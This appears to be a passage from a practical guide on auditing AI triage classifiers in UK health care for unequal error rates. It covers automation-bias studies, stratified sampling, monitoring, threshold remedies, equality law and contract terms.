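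None of this is possible unless the software keeps the classifier's label, the reviewer's label and the time of each. Some systems overwrite the classifier's label when staff change it, so the auditor should check for this before launch.

The auditor also needs reference labels from people who have not seen the classifier's answer. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* compares the software's recommendations with the decisions of nurses who reviewed the cases afterwards. If the nurses could see the recommendations, they may have deferred to some of them, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

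*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court paperwork, looked at cases in which the AI's recommendation was wrong and compared how many assisted reviewers corrected with how many unassisted reviewers got right. Assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse. A practice could run a similar check by having staff read a sample of messages with the labels hidden, then comparing the results for each group.

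### Fewer errors but longer waits

Earlier, a new version of the classifier answered "unknown" for eight of Group A's urgent messages and 15 of Group B's. Suppose staff act on flagged messages within 20 minutes but take four hours to reach the "unknown" ones, among which they overlook one urgent message from each group.

| Urgent messages | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, action after 20 minutes | 720 | 80 |
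| "Unknown", action after four hours | 7 | 14 |
| "Unknown", overlooked by staff | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled routine and never corrected | 72 | 5 |
| **Miss rate after review** | **9.1%** | **6.0%** |
| **Average wait for messages that staff acted on** | **22 minutes** | **53 minutes** |

Group B has fewer missed messages but a much longer average wait. The median wait is 20 minutes in both groups, so an auditor who reported only medians would overlook the delay. It is better to report the share of urgent messages that waited longer than a set limit. With a limit of one hour, that share is 14% for Group B and under 1% for Group A.

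Such a delay may matter legally. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analysed abstention under the Equality Act, using lending and reoffending risk as examples. They argue that sending one group more often into a slower and less consistent process can be a "particular disadvantage", the second element of indirect discrimination, even though the same abstention rule applies to everyone. They prefer a design in which staff always see the label, with a warning when the model is uncertain.

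Sargeant and colleagues do not claim that such warnings lead to better decisions. They cite research in which most people's overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. That evidence comes from outside health care, but it is a good reason to measure correction rates rather than assume that reviewers will help the group for which the tool makes more errors.

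### When the advice is biased

The most direct test of how clinicians respond to biased advice dates from 2021. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, whose race and religion the researchers varied at random. The clinicians could send medical help or, if they thought he might become violent, call the police. Some received no advice, while others received it from an unbiased model or from one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

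Clinicians who received no advice showed no sign of bias. Among those who received recommendations from the biased model, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (95% interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention (1.01 to 2.21). Other clinicians received the biased model's output as a flag for risk of violence, with no recommended action. For the same two comparisons, their odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, neither significantly different from 1.

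The wording clearly affected whether clinicians followed the biased model. A recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would follow it, while a flag had no detectable effect. The evidence that flags removed the racial gap is weaker than this, and weaker than the result for religion. Each version had only 80 to 90 clinicians, and a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a difference as large as that between 1.54 and 1.12 would arise by chance about one time in four.

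The pre-filled form in PATCHS is more like a recommendation than a flag, so a practice could try leaving the field blank and see whether staff correct more errors.

More recently, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that was not biased. Fifty American physicians watched an actor describe chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions and could change their answers after getting advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

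The advice helped both patients equally, so the existing gap hardly changed. But the experiment used a single case with 25 physicians per patient, and it cannot show whether the physicians would have resisted advice that favoured one patient.

### When the advice is wrong

People tend to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Even advice that is equally good for all groups therefore causes some harm when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Correction rates could therefore differ between groups of patients simply because one group's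 messages arrive more often when junior staff are on duty.

Training in AI does not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which AI-trained physicians received either correct or partly wrong advice from a language model. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from KAUST, a Saudi university. According to the announcement, the comparison group had no AI advice, but the trial's own description says it had error-free advice. If the trial's description is right, some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

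Staff may also make different mistakes when a classifier abstains. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians nine cases each of patients struggling to breathe. The clinicians chose treatments for three cases without help and for six with a model that estimated the chances of three possible causes. For half of the clinicians, the model withheld its wrong estimates and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. The figures below cover only cases where the model's estimate was wrong or withheld.

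| | No AI | Wrong estimates shown | Estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong estimates prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld estimate to mean that the patient was well, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

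An auditor therefore cannot assume that staff read an "unknown" message as carefully as they would without a classifier. If the same 11-point increase applied to the triage example, staff would miss one or two more of every 100 urgent messages from Group B, and about one more of every 900 from Group A.

### Whether explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether an explanation beside each label helps staff notice mistakes, as suppliers often suggest. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) found that simple explanations had no more influence on 86 intensive care doctors than the AI's suggestion alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that misleading answers removed much of the benefit of AI help, and that showing the model's reasoning did not restore it.

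Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice, and the other two formats raised it by less. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of assessments if they saw the list, and in about 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning.

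However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (16 of 20 cases, against 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first choice on the list). Among cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Much of its benefit may therefore have come from better advice rather than better checking. A health body should test whether explanations help, using the correction rate for each group as the measure.

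### Why a random check of 100 records can miss a failing group

As a safeguard, staff commonly check 100 random records from each batch and accept the batch if at least 90 are correct. The UK Health Security Agency does this with birthplaces that its tool has settled without human review.

Suppose one group makes up 5% of the records and the tool gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 8% for everyone else. Overall accuracy is:

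1 − (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.08) = 90.9%

The sample will include about five of the group's records, and one or two of those will be wrong. Nobody could recognise a problem from so few. The pass mark does not help either, as the chance of passing shows:

| Error rate in the small group | Overall accuracy | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, the same as everyone else | 92.0% | 82% |
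| 30% | 90.9% | 70% |
| 100% | 87.4% | 27% |

Even if the tool got all the group's records wrong, the batch would pass more than one time in four. A tool that worked equally well for everyone would fail nearly one time in five, so a failed check is not much evidence of a problem with the group either.

The check suits triage even less, because so few messages are urgent that a classifier that labelled every message "routine" would usually pass.

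### A stratified check that would find it

Sampling each group separately solves this problem. If staff check 50 records from the small group and 50 from everyone else, the workload is the same, but they should find about 15 errors in the first set and 4 in the second. With those counts, Newcombe's method gives an interval of 7 to 37 percentage points for the difference in error rates, which excludes zero.

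A simple rule is to investigate any group with nine or more errors in 50 records. This would detect a true error rate of 30% about 98% of the time, and would wrongly flag a group with an 8% error rate less than 2% of the time. With ten groups, staff would have to check 500 records, and the chance of at least one false alert would be about 15%.

The rule is much less likely to detect a moderate problem, such as a true error rate of 15%, which it would catch only about one time in three. The auditor should therefore also add up each group's results over several quarters. To estimate overall accuracy from a stratified sample, the auditor weights each group's results by its share of all records.

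For triage, staff should sample flagged and unflagged messages separately within each group. If the records contain no patient details, as with the birthplace tool, staff can group entries by the label the tool assigned. For example, they might check 50 entries labelled "Chile" and find that some of the patients came from Santiago in the Philippines, not Santiago in Chile.

### Monitoring after launch

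An audit describes a tool at one point in time, but the tool, its users and its patients all change. Shaw and colleagues say there is very little evidence on how to evaluate AI triage in the NHS, and they plan to produce a framework for evaluation and monitoring by the end of January 2027. The National Commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their working lives, and the industry body techUK had asked the MHRA to define what it expects, including what should trigger escalation. Until there are detailed rules, a health body has to set its own monitoring schedule.

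How often to calculate a measure depends mainly on how much data it needs:

| What to calculate for each group | How often | Reference labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on a fixed set of 200 old messages, compared with last time | Weekly, if an outside company runs the model | No |
| Flag rate, "unknown" rate, share reviewed and waiting time | Monthly | No |
| Errors in a stratified sample, and the correction rate | Quarterly | Yes |
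| Miss rate and false alarm rate after review, with intervals | Yearly, or once there are enough urgent messages | Yes |

Monthly figures for small groups vary a lot by chance. If Group B sends 2,000 messages a year, it sends about 167 a month. With a flag rate of 8.75%, the classifier would flag about 15 of them on average, but anything from 7 to 22 would be unremarkable. A common rule is to investigate only when a figure falls outside these limits:

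usual rate ± 3 × √[usual rate × (1 − usual rate) ÷ number of messages]

For Group B, the limits are about 2% and 15%. Checking four measures for ten groups every month means 480 comparisons a year, which should produce about one false alert. Real changes can also cause an alert. For example, a winter virus may raise flag rates in every group, so a change in one group alone is more suspicious.

### What should trigger a fresh audit

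Some events make earlier results unreliable at once, so the health body should not wait for the next scheduled check:

- the supplier changes the model, or the settings that control how it answers;
- someone edits the prompt, its examples or the threshold;
- the form, keyword filter, lookup table or other software around the model changes;
- the tool starts serving different patients, for example after a practice merger or the opening of accommodation for refugees;
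- staff change how they review labels, for instance by no longer reading unflagged messages;
- a monitoring figure crosses its limit, or one serious incident suggests a fault that could affect others.

Model changes can be hard to notice. Goh and colleagues found that ChatGPT had earlier recommended sending the patient in the chest pain case to the emergency department, but by May 2024 it sometimes recommended a test within two to three days. A contract should require the supplier to give notice of any change, and the weekly run of old messages can reveal unannounced ones. If the noise floor is 2%, about four of the 200 labels will change between runs of the same version, so twenty changes would suggest a new one.

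After a change to the model or prompt, the auditor can rerun the labelled test set and count, for each group, the messages that only the old version got right and those that only the new version got right. Because both versions classify the same messages, this detects smaller changes than comparing two different samples would. UKHSA similarly reruns its labelled test data whenever it launches a new model.

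A saved test set cannot show how the tool performs for patients who were not in it. When the population changes, staff have to label new messages. They should also add recent messages every year, because new illnesses, medicines and slang appear.

### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints and incident reports can reveal failures that do not show up in the figures, such as a fault affecting three patients with the same rare disability. They can also arrive sooner than a quarterly sample. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), a statement from England's health safety investigator, calls for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns. In practice, staff need a button beside the label to report it as wrong, and patients need a way to complain without using the online form that failed them.

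For each report, the health body should save the original text, the classifier's version and label, and the reviewer's decision. A clinician can then judge whether the label was wrong, and an analyst can search for similar messages that nobody complained about. If a patient with aphasia reports a missed emergency, for example, the analyst can find other short, broken messages from the past year and have someone read them.

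Complaint numbers are a poor measure of bias. Patients cannot complain about a classifier if they never learn that it handled their message, and people who struggle with English or distrust the practice may be less likely to complain about anything. Few complaints from Group B could mean good service or poor access to the complaints process. The equality duty continues for as long as the tool is in use, and *Bridges* established that a lack of complaints does not excuse a public body from checking for bias.

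A health body should also find out what has gone wrong elsewhere, because a fault that harms one patient at each of 50 practices may look like bad luck at each one. If the tool is a medical device, staff can report incidents to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, which the National Commission wants to improve, according to HTN. The MHRA reports that the Commission also recommended letting the public search for safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents. That would let a practice check for problems elsewhere without relying on the supplier to mention them.

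## Acting on a difference and recording the decision

When an audit finds that a classifier misses urgent messages from one group more often than from others, the health body has to find out why before it chooses a remedy. For example, rewriting the prompt will not help if the software cuts off the end of long messages, and more training data will not help if the reference labels are wrong.

### Sorting the errors by cause

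In the worked example, the classifier missed 80 of Group A's 800 urgent messages and 20 of Group B's 100. A clinician can read 100 messages in a few hours. Ideally two people do this separately, without knowing which group each patient belongs to, and note the likeliest cause of each miss. Suppose they find the following:

| Likely cause | Group A: missed | Group A: per 100 urgent messages | Group B: missed, of 100 urgent messages |
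|---|---|---|---|
| Patient gave few details | 44 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar phrase for a symptom | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Software cut off the end of the message | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Reference-label error (message was really routine) | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **80** | **10** | **20** |

Too little detail is the most common cause of errors overall, but it does not explain the gap between the groups because it affects both about equally. Unfamiliar phrases account for seven of the gap's ten percentage points, which could not have been found by reading only Group B's errors. Cut-off messages account for another 3.5 points. They caused only four errors in each group, but Group A sent eight times as many urgent messages, so Group B's error rate from this cause was eight times as high. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

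The developer should then change one part of the system at a time, rerun the same labelled messages and count both kinds of error in each group. If the prompt and the threshold change together, nobody can tell which one helped. The developer should also keep some labelled messages unused until the end, because trying 20 prompts on the same 100 misses will probably turn up one that suits those messages by luck.

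### A gap that came from 29 patients

In *Toward structuring real-world data*, Preston, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a model to identify details such as the site of the tumour from American cancer patients' notes. They used a cancer registry's entries as reference labels. On test patients from Oregon, the model identified the site correctly for 69.6% of White patients but 48.3% of Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients.

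The model did not receive patients' ethnicity, but the notes might have contained clues to it. To check whether the model relied on these clues, the researchers used another program to find words that could reveal ethnicity, such as surnames and place names. They compared these with the words that had the highest "attention", a weight the model uses when it combines the words of a text. Fewer than 2% of the high-attention words could reveal ethnicity.

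That result makes heavy reliance on names and places unlikely, but it rules out little else. The researchers acknowledge that attention may not explain a model's decision. The 2% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the words in the notes revealed ethnicity. If only 0.5% did, a share near 2% would mean that the model gave those words extra weight. A model can also do worse for a group without using ethnicity at all, for example because the group's patients have rarer tumours or more of their reports are missing.

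In a larger test, on more than ten times as much data from outside Oregon, the difference was under 3%. The researchers concluded that the original gap was probably due to chance, because it came from only 29 patients. The model was right for 14 of them. If its true accuracy for this group were 69.6%, a result that low would occur about one time in 75. The researchers had compared eight tumour details across every gender and ethnic group, so one such result is not surprising. But the larger test could not detect a fault confined to Oregon's hospitals, because its patients came from other states.

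Checking the 15 wrong answers would have taken little extra time, since registry staff using the team's software could verify an answer in one or two minutes. The researchers read 50 errors from the whole test set and found that many were the registry's mistakes, but they did not break these down by ethnicity.

In the same study, reading the model's errors also helped explain why its score for tumour type fell from 87.2 in Oregon to 80.5 in Washington State. Much of the fall came from registry staff recording different levels of detail, such as "non-small cell lung cancer" where others would put "adenocarcinoma", its most common type. Training the model on more Oregon patients would not have fixed this inconsistency.

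### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better reference labels | Errors learned from wrong labels, and misleading test results | Clinicians' time |
| More training data | Phrases or conditions the model has rarely seen | Months of collecting and labelling |
| A changed prompt | Unclear definitions and unhelpful examples | Cheap to try, but can cause new errors elsewhere |
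| Removing identity details | Labels that depend on the patient's stated identity | Loses age and sex where they matter medically |
| Abstaining more often | Wrong guesses on doubtful messages | Staff time and longer waits |
| A lower threshold for everyone | True cases that score just below the threshold | More false alarms |
| A different threshold for each group | Unequal miss rates | Serious legal risk, and staff must know each patient's group |
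| Not using the tool | All of the classifier's errors | A return to staff's own errors and delays |

More training data helps most when it targets a known error. Preston and colleagues also built a classifier to find newly diagnosed cancer patients, but it often flagged people before their diagnosis. After the team added 9,836 training examples from the months before diagnosis, the classifier's F1 score rose from 91.4 to 97.3.

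Recent results for the simpler remedies are mixed. In EQUITRIAGE, removing identity details nearly eliminated label changes for one of the five models, but instructions to ignore demographics had no consistent effect. In the 2026 study of model teams, removing race barely affected accuracy. Removing such details would not help Group B in the example, whose messages the classifier missed because of their wording.

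When a classifier abstains, staff have to review the record themselves. According to a UK government report, the tuberculosis tool reduced the number of birthplace records that needed full manual review from about 40,000 a year to about 6,000. If the tool abstained on a further 10% of the 40,000, staff would review another 4,000, which at two minutes each would take about 133 hours a year. Staff also have to read those records carefully. In the 2025 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding a model's wrong estimates prevented unnecessary treatments but not missed ones.

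None of these recent results shows how much a remedy narrows a gap in miss rates between patient groups, so a health body has to measure that on its own messages.

Before it abandons a tool, the body also needs to know how well staff manage without it. If urgent messages from both groups waited three hours before the tool was introduced, Group B may be better off with a classifier that works less well for them than with none. But withdrawing the tool may be the right choice if experienced receptionists used to catch nearly all of Group B's emergencies.

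### Lowering the threshold for everyone

Suppose the practice lowers the threshold for all patients:

| | Group A: before | Group A: after | Group B: before | Group B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent messages | 80 (10%) | 56 (7%) | 20 (20%) | 12 (12%) |
| False alarms | 360 (5%) | 576 (8%) | 95 (5%) | 152 (8%) |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 56% | 46% | 37% |

For every 10,000 messages, the classifier now catches 32 more urgent ones and makes 273 more false alarms, or about 8.5 for each extra urgent message. A practice should make the change if it would accept at least that many false alarms to catch one more urgent message, but not otherwise. If each false alarm takes five minutes of staff time, the extra work comes to about 23 hours.

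The practice should also check whether it now takes longer to respond to the urgent messages it was already catching. Flags rise by 24%, from 1,255 to 1,560, so a patient with chest pain may wait behind more people with minor complaints. Nearly two-thirds of Group B's flags are now wrong, up from just over half.

The gap has halved, from ten percentage points to five, but Group B's urgent messages are still 1.7 times as likely to be missed. By Newcombe's method, the interval for the new gap runs from −0.4 to 13 points. Although it includes zero, this does not mean that the problem has gone. Lowering the threshold until the tool flagged every message would close the gap but make the tool useless.

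### Separate thresholds and direct discrimination

The practice could instead lower the threshold for Group B alone until the miss rates match. Suppose it flags Group B's messages at a score of 30% and Group A's at 40%. A Group A patient whose message scores 35% stays in the ordinary queue, while a Group B patient with the same score goes to the top. The Group A patient could claim direct race discrimination, for which the law allows no justification. The same applies to thresholds that differ by sex.

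The practice's best reply would be to argue that the two patients' circumstances are not comparable. This argument might work if a score of 35% meant a 35% chance of an emergency in Group A but a 50% chance in Group B, because the lower threshold would then correct a faulty score. It would fail if the scores were well calibrated in both groups, as in the earlier example, because the two patients would then be equally likely to have an emergency. Even if the scores were faulty, it is uncertain whether a British court would accept the argument.

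The rules for age and disability differ from those for the other protected characteristics. A health body can try to justify different thresholds by age. It can also treat disabled patients more favourably than non-disabled patients without directly discriminating against anyone, so it could send every message from patients with aphasia straight to staff.

Lawyers disagree about how to classify such corrections, though most of the debate concerns EU law and employment. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that many such corrections prevent discrimination and should not count as favouring a group. It cites Breeze, a Dutch dating app that asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and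 that Breeze had a duty to act.

*Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) takes the opposite position. It relies on cases in which the EU's Court of Justice restricted hiring methods that aim for equal outcomes. In *Kalanke*, an employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented at that pay level. The Court ruled this unlawful because the preference was automatic. In *Marschall*, it allowed a similar policy under which an individual man's circumstances could still outweigh the preference. A fixed threshold for each group does not allow such exceptions.

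The disagreement is about whether the unadjusted classifier is a fair starting point. If it is, a lower threshold for Group B gives that group preferential treatment, but if the classifier already overlooks Group B's emergencies for no medical reason, the lower threshold removes a disadvantage. The second description fits the worked example better, but a Group A patient still waits longer than a Group B patient with the same risk.

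*Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that EU law must generally allow people to correct a biased procedure, but that changes made before or during training are easier to justify than adjustments to the results. Making changes at these earlier stages also seems safer in Britain. A practice can compare several versions of a classifier, choose one with low miss rates in both groups and apply it identically to everyone.

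Making the tool worse for Group A would also equalise the miss rates, but no patient would benefit. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes a case about workers' religion in which the Court of Justice refused to let equality be restored by withdrawing a benefit from the advantaged group, and required that everyone receive it.

### What positive action allows

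British law permits but never requires "positive action", which means treating a group more favourably to overcome a disadvantage, meet different needs or raise low participation. The EHRC explains the rules in its code of practice on the *Equality Act 2010*. The code had come into force in Great Britain by early August 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain*.

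The body needs evidence that the disadvantage, need or low participation exists, and its action must be proportionate. The code gives the example of a judo organisation that wants to attract more women. Doubling women's prize money would probably be disproportionate, because it would benefit only women who already compete, but free taster sessions for women would probably be lawful. The code's health examples include extra clinics for a racial group with particular health needs.

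A practice could therefore offer Group B extra help with the online form, or a telephone line staffed by people who speak the relevant languages. A lower threshold for Group B alone would be harder to defend, because the action must go no further than necessary and a change for everyone has already halved the gap. The practice should take legal advice before setting one.

Positive action should also end when the reason for it no longer applies. In another of the code's examples, a beauty college offers free introductory courses to Bangladeshi people because few have enrolled. The college loses its legal basis for the offer once enough Bangladeshi people have enrolled. The EHRC advises organisations to write an action plan that includes their evidence, their reasoning on whether the action is proportionate, and a timetable for measuring progress.

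### Writing down the decision

A decision record should let someone outside the practice understand what the decision-maker knew and why they went ahead. It can be short:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use version 3.2 with the lower threshold from 1 March 2027 |
| Aim | Get urgent patients seen sooner |
| Evidence | 10,000 labelled messages, 900 of them urgent; a trial in which staff acted on flagged messages in 20 minutes, against three hours without the tool |
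| Alternatives | Old threshold: 32 more misses. New prompt: no improvement. Separate thresholds: rejected on legal advice. No tool: longer waits for both groups |
| Remaining gap | Misses 12 of 100 urgent messages in Group B and 56 of 800 in Group A; gap of 5 points, interval −0.4 to 13 |
| Further action | Staff read all unflagged messages within two hours; supplier adds Group B's phrases to its training data by June |
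| Accepted by | Senior partner, 14 January 2027, after reading the full audit |
| Review | 1 September 2027, or at once if the supplier changes the model |
| Reason to stop | Miss rate above 15% in any group at review |

The entry on alternatives matters most if someone challenges the decision, because the body may have to show that nothing less harmful would have worked. The entry should describe what the body tested and what happened, since merely stating that it considered other options proves nothing. A body that knew about a gap and weighed it is in a stronger legal position than one that never looked for one, like South Wales Police in *Bridges*, so it should record any remaining gap even though this may feel like an admission of guilt.

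### The equality impact assessment

The decision record covers one choice, while an equality impact assessment covers the effects of the whole policy on people with each protected characteristic. *Artificial intelligence in public services*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, summarises the EHRC's checklist for public bodies that use AI. The body gathers evidence, including from patients and community groups, and asks whether the system could cause discrimination or help to reduce it. It then decides whether to continue, change or stop. It has to consider every characteristic, even those with little data, but need not give them all equal weight. The EHRC also advises public bodies to record how decision-makers used the assessment and to publish the results.

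An assessment can have a heading for every protected characteristic and still reveal little about any of them. The UK government published an assessment of a planned single patient record with its *Health Bill* (2026). The most useful parts give specific information, such as that 15% of disabled people had never used the internet in 2020, compared with 3% of other people, and how relatives could get access on a patient's behalf. But several paragraphs about fragmented records and cyber security are repeated almost word for word under disability, sex, sexual orientation and race. General statements were hard to avoid because the system does not exist yet. A body that already runs a classifier can measure its errors, so it should put each group's error counts under the relevant heading.

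### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies use to publish information about their algorithms. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires its use by government departments and by arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The government only recommends it for the wider public sector, which includes NHS trusts.

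The requirement covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them, and the policy mentions triage. It applies from the pilot stage. Enforcement is fairly light. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments making certain high-risk spending requests must explain how they will comply, but failing to comply does not automatically block the funding.

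The guidance, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), asks for several things an auditor can use:

- how well the model performs for different groups, and what the body did about any problems;
- sensitive attributes in the data, including proxies for protected characteristics;
- how complete and representative the data are;
- the alternatives considered, the risks and any impact assessments;
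- the senior person accountable for the tool.

Completing a record takes about three to five hours once the team has the information. Government staff check that the record is clear and complete, but they do not check the tool, so publication is not evidence that a classifier is fair. The guidance includes an invented example of a school-admissions tool that must score above 0.85 for "demographic parity" by sex and religion. A triage team should not copy this example, because demographic parity cannot detect missed emergencies.

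The UK Health Security Agency entered "None" under sensitive attributes in the record for its tuberculosis tool. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance, which lists birthplace as a possible proxy for race. The record's section on impact assessments mentions data protection but no equality impact assessment, although the agency may have done one without publishing it.

In a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026), a health minister announced plans to publish more records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), covering uses of AI on the NHS Federated Data Platform, which 168 trusts had joined. Asked about independent scrutiny for bias, the minister referred to data protection assessments and review groups, but gave no error rates for any group of patients.

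### Contract terms that secure test data

The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* stresses that public authorities remain responsible for assessing and monitoring the effects on equality when they outsource work. The EHRC recommends that contracts require suppliers to comply with the duty and provide the information needed for monitoring.

That wording is too general to guarantee useful data. A more precise clause might read: "For each version, the supplier will state how many urgent and routine messages it tested from each ethnic group, and how many of each it labelled wrongly." The contract should also:

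- let the body test the tool on its own labelled messages, before purchase and after every change;
- give the body the label, score, version and time for every message, including those the tool did not flag;
- require notice, such as 30 days, before the supplier changes the model, prompt or threshold;
- stop the supplier from training the model on the body's test messages, which would make later scores look too good;
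- allow the body to publish the results and show them to an outside auditor;
- set a deadline for fixing a serious gap, and let the body leave without penalty if the supplier misses it.

If the supplier builds on another company's model, it needs matching terms with that company, or it may be unable to give notice of changes. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) provides sample clauses and a checklist to use before buying, though a British body would have to adapt them.

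The best time to ask is before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The government advises public bodies to state their expectations on transparency in the invitation to tender. GP practices will usually get better terms if they negotiate together or through their integrated care board.

### A checklist for judging someone else's audit

Few audits will do well on every row. The most serious failing is omitting the counts for each group, because nobody can check the conclusions without them.

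| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which version, prompt, threshold and use did the auditor test? | The report gives only the product's name |
| Who did the work, and could anyone repeat it? | The supplier tested its own tool on secret data |
| Did the test cover the whole system? | It covered only the language model |
| How did the auditor learn each patient's group? | Patients with no recorded ethnicity disappear |
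| Who set the reference labels? | Another model did, and no expert checked a sample |
| Does the report count misses and false alarms for each group? | It gives only accuracy, F1 or a four-fifths ratio |
| How many true cases did each group have? | It gives only the total number of texts |
| Does every gap have an interval? | "No significant difference" stands in for "equal" |
| Does any counterfactual test include a noise floor and the direction of flips? | It gives a single flip rate |
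| What happened to "unknown" answers? | The error rates leave them out |
| Did the auditor measure errors and waits after staff review? | "A human always makes the final decision" |
| Which characteristics did the auditor not examine, and why? | The report never mentions disability |
| Did anyone read the errors before choosing a remedy? | The remedy is "more diverse data", with no diagnosis |
| Who accepted the remaining gap, and when will they review it? | There is no name or date |
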